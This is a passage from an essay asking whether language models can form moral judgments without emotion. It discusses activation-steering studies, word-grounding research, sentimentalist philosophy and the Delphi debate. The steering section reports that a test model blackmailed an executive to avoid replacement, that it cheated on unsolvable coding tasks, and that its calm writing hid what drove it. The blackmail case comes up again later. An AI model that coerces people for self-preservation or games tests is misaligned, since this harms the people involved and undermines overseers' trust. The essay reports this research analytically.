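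Yu and colleagues also argue that the separate directions support moral foundations theory over Schein and Gray's harm-based account, but this doesn't follow. Stories about disloyal employees and stories about cruelty to animals describe different events in different words, so a model would probably represent them differently even if people condemned both for the harm they perceive.

### Steering emotion in Claude

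The most detailed evidence on emotion comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then used its activations on those stories to find a direction in its activation space for each emotion.

These directions respond to more than emotion words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active, even though the user was still cheerful.

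The researchers found that the emotion directions mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, and that the same directions apply to fictional characters, users and Claude's own replies. They found none reserved for Claude and no sign of a lasting mood. An emotion described in a scenario could therefore affect the verdict if an opening like "Feeling joy, I…" activates a direction that also influences the model's answer. That is only a guess, because the study's main experiments measured other kinds of behavior.

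One experiment measured Claude's preferences by having it choose between pairs of 64 activities. The researchers used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Steering the model toward "blissful" while it read about an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering toward "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

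Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it is about to be replaced by a newer system and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Slight steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and slight steering toward "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

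In coding tasks with no legitimate solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered toward it. In one example, the steered model cheated even though its writing showed no desperation. A calm explanation is therefore weak evidence that emotion-related activity played no part in a decision.

The experiments are good evidence that emotion representations influence what this model does. But they cover only one model, which outside researchers can't examine in the same way, and they measured its preferences and conduct, not its ratings of other people's acts. Stanford's Luo Lab, commenting on the study, says it is debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

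Steering could still work somewhat like the imaginary drug that removes only the horror of pushing the man off the footbridge. A researcher could suppress a model's direction for horror while it rates the push, then compare that rating with its usual one. A milder rating could mean that horror normally makes the model's rating harsher, but it could also mean that steering made the model less sensitive to the harm itself. The Tylenol test suggests that a direction named after an emotion can also carry information about danger, which suppressing the direction might remove. The researcher would need to check that the steered model still predicts that the push would kill the man.

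## Whether prediction without feeling is enough

Suppose a researcher suppressed every emotion direction in a model and its moral ratings still matched people's. The model could then predict moral judgments without anything like feeling. It would still be uncertain whether the model makes a moral judgment of its own when it calls an act wrong, and whether its verdicts are good. Similarly, an anthropologist can predict which acts a village will condemn without condemning them herself, and the villagers may be mistaken even when their condemnation is sincere.

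### Predicting judgments without feeling

Optimists argue that a model can predict moral judgments without feelings because text preserves what feelings lead people to say. Research on color words offers an encouraging comparison. It suggests that people born with limited vision understand and respond to these words much as sighted people do, although they can't have learned the colors by seeing them.

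The pessimistic argument is that writers leave out what readers can supply from their own experience. Few accounts of a fight describe how hitting someone feels in the arm. A person who encounters a new kind of act can also consult their own reaction to it, while a model has to extrapolate from acts that people have already written about.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* sensibly argues that a language model without bodily experience may still be a model of the mind, depending on whether its answers measurably differ from people's. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such differences in the meanings of about 4,400 English words. In earlier studies, people had rated words on seven general features, including how good or bad the thing is (valence) and how exciting it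 is (arousal), and on how much they experience the thing through six senses and movements of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues asked four models from 2023 the same questions.

The table shows how closely each model's valence ratings correlated with people's average ratings. It also gives the number of features on which the model's ratings resembled one person's about as closely as two people's ratings resemble each other.

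| Model | Valence, r | General features | Senses | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0.87 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 0.78 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on visual features, so the images may have helped. But Gemini didn't reach the human level on any of the senses or on movement, and the companies disclose too little about training for anyone to isolate the cause.

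Valence is the closest of these features to a moral rating, so the high correlations are encouraging for predicting moral judgment. They are not enough on their own, because valence also covers things that are good or bad but not moral matters, such as illness and bad weather. The bodily features could matter too, if people sense that an act is wrong partly through a tight chest or a turning stomach. On sensations inside the body, GPT-4 did about as well as another person would, but the other three models did much worse.

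The pattern hardly changed when Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete each word was, although one might expect bodily experience to matter less for abstract words such as "justice".

Prompts about what "you" experience initially produced replies that the model had no body, so the researchers asked what "human beings" experience instead. That wording suits the question of prediction, which requires knowledge of other people's feelings but no feelings of one's own. But the study covers only single words, so it can't show how well a model would predict people's reactions to an act.

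Rating scales also give models the property to look for. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people come up with the properties of abstract concepts on their own, and found a large and consistent difference between people and 21 models. Tests that use moral scenarios may miss a similar weakness, since Kilov and colleagues found that some models had trouble picking out the relevant facts when they weren't highlighted.

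The models' weakness on bodily features may not be permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' answers. Such ratings can apparently supply some of the information that ordinary prose leaves out.

More data could settle how much a predictor loses by having no feelings. Researchers could describe unfamiliar acts, measure how strongly people's bodies react to each description, and estimate how often people write about similar acts. If models made larger errors on acts that provoke stronger bodily reactions, even after accounting for how often people write about similar acts, feeling would probably contribute something that text doesn't convey. If they didn't, the pessimistic argument would be much weaker.

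### Making a moral judgment of one's own

Even perfect prediction wouldn't satisfy a philosopher who thinks that moral judgment requires feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* describes two forms of this view. Explanatory sentimentalists hold that feelings fundamentally explain why we think, for example, that a neighbor has done something wrong. Judgment sentimentalists hold that the thought itself consists of an emotion or a similar attitude. The explanatory view leaves some room for a judge without feelings, since a model could copy verdicts that began in other people's feelings, but judgment sentimentalism rules out such a judge.

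The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a version of the stronger claim. He argues that thinking an act is wrong means being disposed to feel certain emotions about it, such as anger at someone who does it and guilt at doing it oneself. Someone can therefore calmly say that tax fraud is wrong, as long as they would feel angry or guilty in the right circumstances. A model that calls an act wrong without any such disposition would resemble an atheist who says that eating pork is a sin. The atheist is describing other people's rule, even if they know exactly which foods it covers.

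Shaun Nichols gives feeling a more limited role. He argues that moral judgment combines a body of rules with an emotional reaction to suffering, and that this reaction makes rules against harm seem more serious than rules of etiquette. A model could learn the rules from text. It could also learn which ones people treat as serious, which would give it a record of how the emotional reaction affects people's judgments.

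Jeanette Kennett's *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002) offers a rationalist reply. Kennett questions the common view that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Researchers have often attributed a lack of empathy to autistic people too, but it is far from clear that autistic people share the psychopath's indifference to morality, and many care a great deal about doing what is right. Kennett concludes that the evidence favors Kant, who based morality on reason, over Hume, who based it on feeling. In her view, psychopaths mainly lack a concern to act on reasons.

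If Kennett is right, a model's lack of empathy wouldn't by itself stop it from being a moral agent. But her argument from autism is weaker than it looks. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) objects to how philosophers move from claims about empathy in autism to conclusions about moral agency. Many psychologists think autism mainly affects how easily someone reads other people's feelings, not how much they care once they understand. Autistic people also feel anger and guilt, which is all that Prinz's theory requires. Kennett's argument therefore counts against treating empathy as essential, but it doesn't provide an example of a moral judge without feelings or show that a language model has the concern for reasons that she puts in empathy's place.

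Motivational internalism holds that a sincere moral judgment must tend to move the person who makes it. On this view, someone who says that lying is wrong but has no reluctance to lie doesn't really think so. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) argues that if internalism is true, emotion is needed to explain this tendency to act, just as the way glass molecules fit together explains why glass tends to break.

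This argument depends on internalism, and its step to emotion can also be doubted for machines. Training might make a model reluctant to deceive people without giving it an emotion. An internalist should therefore look at a model's behavior as well as its ratings. The early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sometimes blackmailed an executive in tests would very probably have said that blackmail is wrong if asked. The blackmail alone doesn't disprove a tendency to refrain, since people also do things they believe are wrong.

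Psychopathy is a natural test case for all these views, because many people with the disorder give ordinary moral verdicts while apparently caring little about them. Prinz and internalists can say that these people use the word "wrong" without making the judgment. Opponents can reply, with Cima and colleagues, that they know right from wrong but don't care. Their answers fit both descriptions. Kennett can accept either, because she attributes their indifference to a failure to respond to reasons. Nichols's theory is easier to test, because it predicts that people with psychopathy will distinguish less sharply between harming someone and breaking a convention. James Blair reported in 1995 that offenders with psychopathy failed to make this distinction. But they treated breaches of convention as seriously as harm, when one would expect them to take both lightly. Later studies haven't consistently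 found that the distinction is missing.

Prinz also cites experiments in which hypnotically induced disgust led people to condemn characters who had done nothing wrong. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, replies that a genuine moral judgment has to respond to reasons. She argues that we can credit those participants with understanding moral concepts only if we suppose they would withdraw the judgment on learning that the hypnosis fully explained it.

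Researchers could apply Jones's standard to models. Suppose a model's choice of whom a self-driving car should spare depends only on how the options are labeled. A researcher could point this out and see whether the model changes its choice. The researcher would also need to make the same claim when it is false, to check whether the model simply agrees with whatever it is told.

Philosophers disagree about how much such experiments can decide. Prinz (2015), in *Naturalizing Metaethics*, promotes an "empirical turn" in the study of what moral judgments are. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, examines the claim by Prinz and Hanno Sauer that existing data show emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment. Jones thinks the evidence Prinz cites fits non-sentimentalist theories equally well.

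Jones is right about the central dispute. More ratings won't settle it, because it is about which meaning of "moral judgment" to adopt. Models already make a great many moral judgments if the term covers any verdict or rating of an act, but a model without feelings makes none, however well it matches people, if the term means an attitude that only a being with feelings can have. Data can still show whether feelings usually cause people's verdicts, whether autistic people lack concern for others, and whether a model's verdicts affect its conduct.

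### Predicting people and judging well

Delphi, the model that learned from 1.7 million crowdworker judgments, started a dispute about something else, which is whether people's verdicts are the right thing to learn. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that training a system like this amounts to making the following number as small as possible:

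loss = −Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is a described situation, jₙ is an annotator's answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting annotators' answers, whether or not those answers are right. Talat and colleagues write that the model at best mimics the population that supplied the answers, at the time it supplied them. In the datasets behind Delphi that reported who the annotators were, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and American.

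Averaging many guesses works well for some questions whose answers can be measured. At a famous contest, for example, the average guess of an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues argue that morality isn't an empirical question of that kind. Their examples of widely accepted wrongs are slavery, which many people once defended, and prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe today.

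An invented town shows what this means for a perfect predictor. A landlord refuses to rent to a family because they are Roma. Of every 100 residents, 80 rate the refusal +2 on the scale from −4 to 4, and 20 rate it −3. The average is

(80 × 2 + 20 × (−3)) / 100 = +1

A perfect predictor answers +1. It can also reproduce the 80–20 split, the residents' reasons, and the way their ratings would change if the family weren't Roma, so it tracks the town's moral judgment in every sense. Taken as a moral verdict, however, +1 amounts to approval of discrimination, and −3 would be a better verdict even though it is a very poor prediction of the town's ratings.

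Now suppose that half of the 80 change their minds and also rate the refusal −3. The average falls to −1, so the perfect predictor's answer changes from approval to condemnation. Both answers are correct as reports of local opinion, even though the landlord has done the same thing in each case.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, reply that Delphi was meant to describe people's moral judgments. They built it to predict the judgments of US participants and released its training data without endorsing those judgments. They trace the method to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in people's judgments of many cases. Rawls later added that ethics must "work from both ends", using principles of justice to correct popular judgments and popular judgments to correct the principles. Jiang and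 colleagues accept that Delphi works only from people's judgments and isn't ready to serve as an authoritative guide for their decisions.

The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice, using 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often those about groups such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that a group "should have" a right instead of "has" it, Delphi disagreed with only 0.2%, so some of the original disagreements may reflect rights that people are denied in practice. Further training on corrected answers, many about race, gender and other identities, lowered the rates to 0.7% for the "has" statements and 0.1% for the "should have" statements.

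Another version combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral principles, such as a rule against killing. It was designed for questions like whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, where Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on such morally charged questions but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

These repairs support Talat and colleagues on the main point. To count a disagreement as an error, Jiang and colleagues had to assume that every group has every human right, whatever annotators say. That is a good assumption, but it comes from a moral principle, not a prediction. Rawls's 1951 proposal was also more selective than Delphi, since he wanted the considered judgments of competent judges, not those of whoever answered.

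Talat and colleagues go too far, however, when they argue that any model that generates moral judgments inevitably sets norms. A model can describe what a population thinks, as in "Most people in this town would call the refusal acceptable", and a researcher studying prejudice might need that description. Delphi phrases such answers as "It's okay", which reads as permission. A system that names the population and reports disagreement within it avoids much of the problem, though some users will still treat the majority view as advice.

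Talat and colleagues also worry about who is responsible for a machine's verdict. The residents can argue with the landlord and hold him responsible, but responsibility for Delphi's verdicts is spread over thousands of crowdworkers who never saw the case, and the model itself can't be held to account. They think moral views improve through open disagreement, which an average of existing opinions can't replace. Making the model's predictions more accurate wouldn't resolve this objection.

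Giving the predictor feelings would not solve this either. The residents have the usual human emotions, and fear or contempt may be why so many of them approve of the refusal. Sympathy could also change their minds once they get to know a Roma family. Feelings can help people notice a wrong or excuse it, so having them doesn't guarantee good judgment. It is harder to say whether anyone could judge well without feelings, because every human example of good judgment comes from someone who has at least some.

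Data could still improve the town's debate. If residents approve of the refusal because they believe Roma tenants don't pay their rent, records could show that they're mistaken. A survey could show that people with Roma neighbors judge the refusal more harshly. But if a resident accepts all of this and still thinks the family's ethnicity is a good enough reason to turn them away, it would take a moral argument rather than another survey to show that he is wrong.
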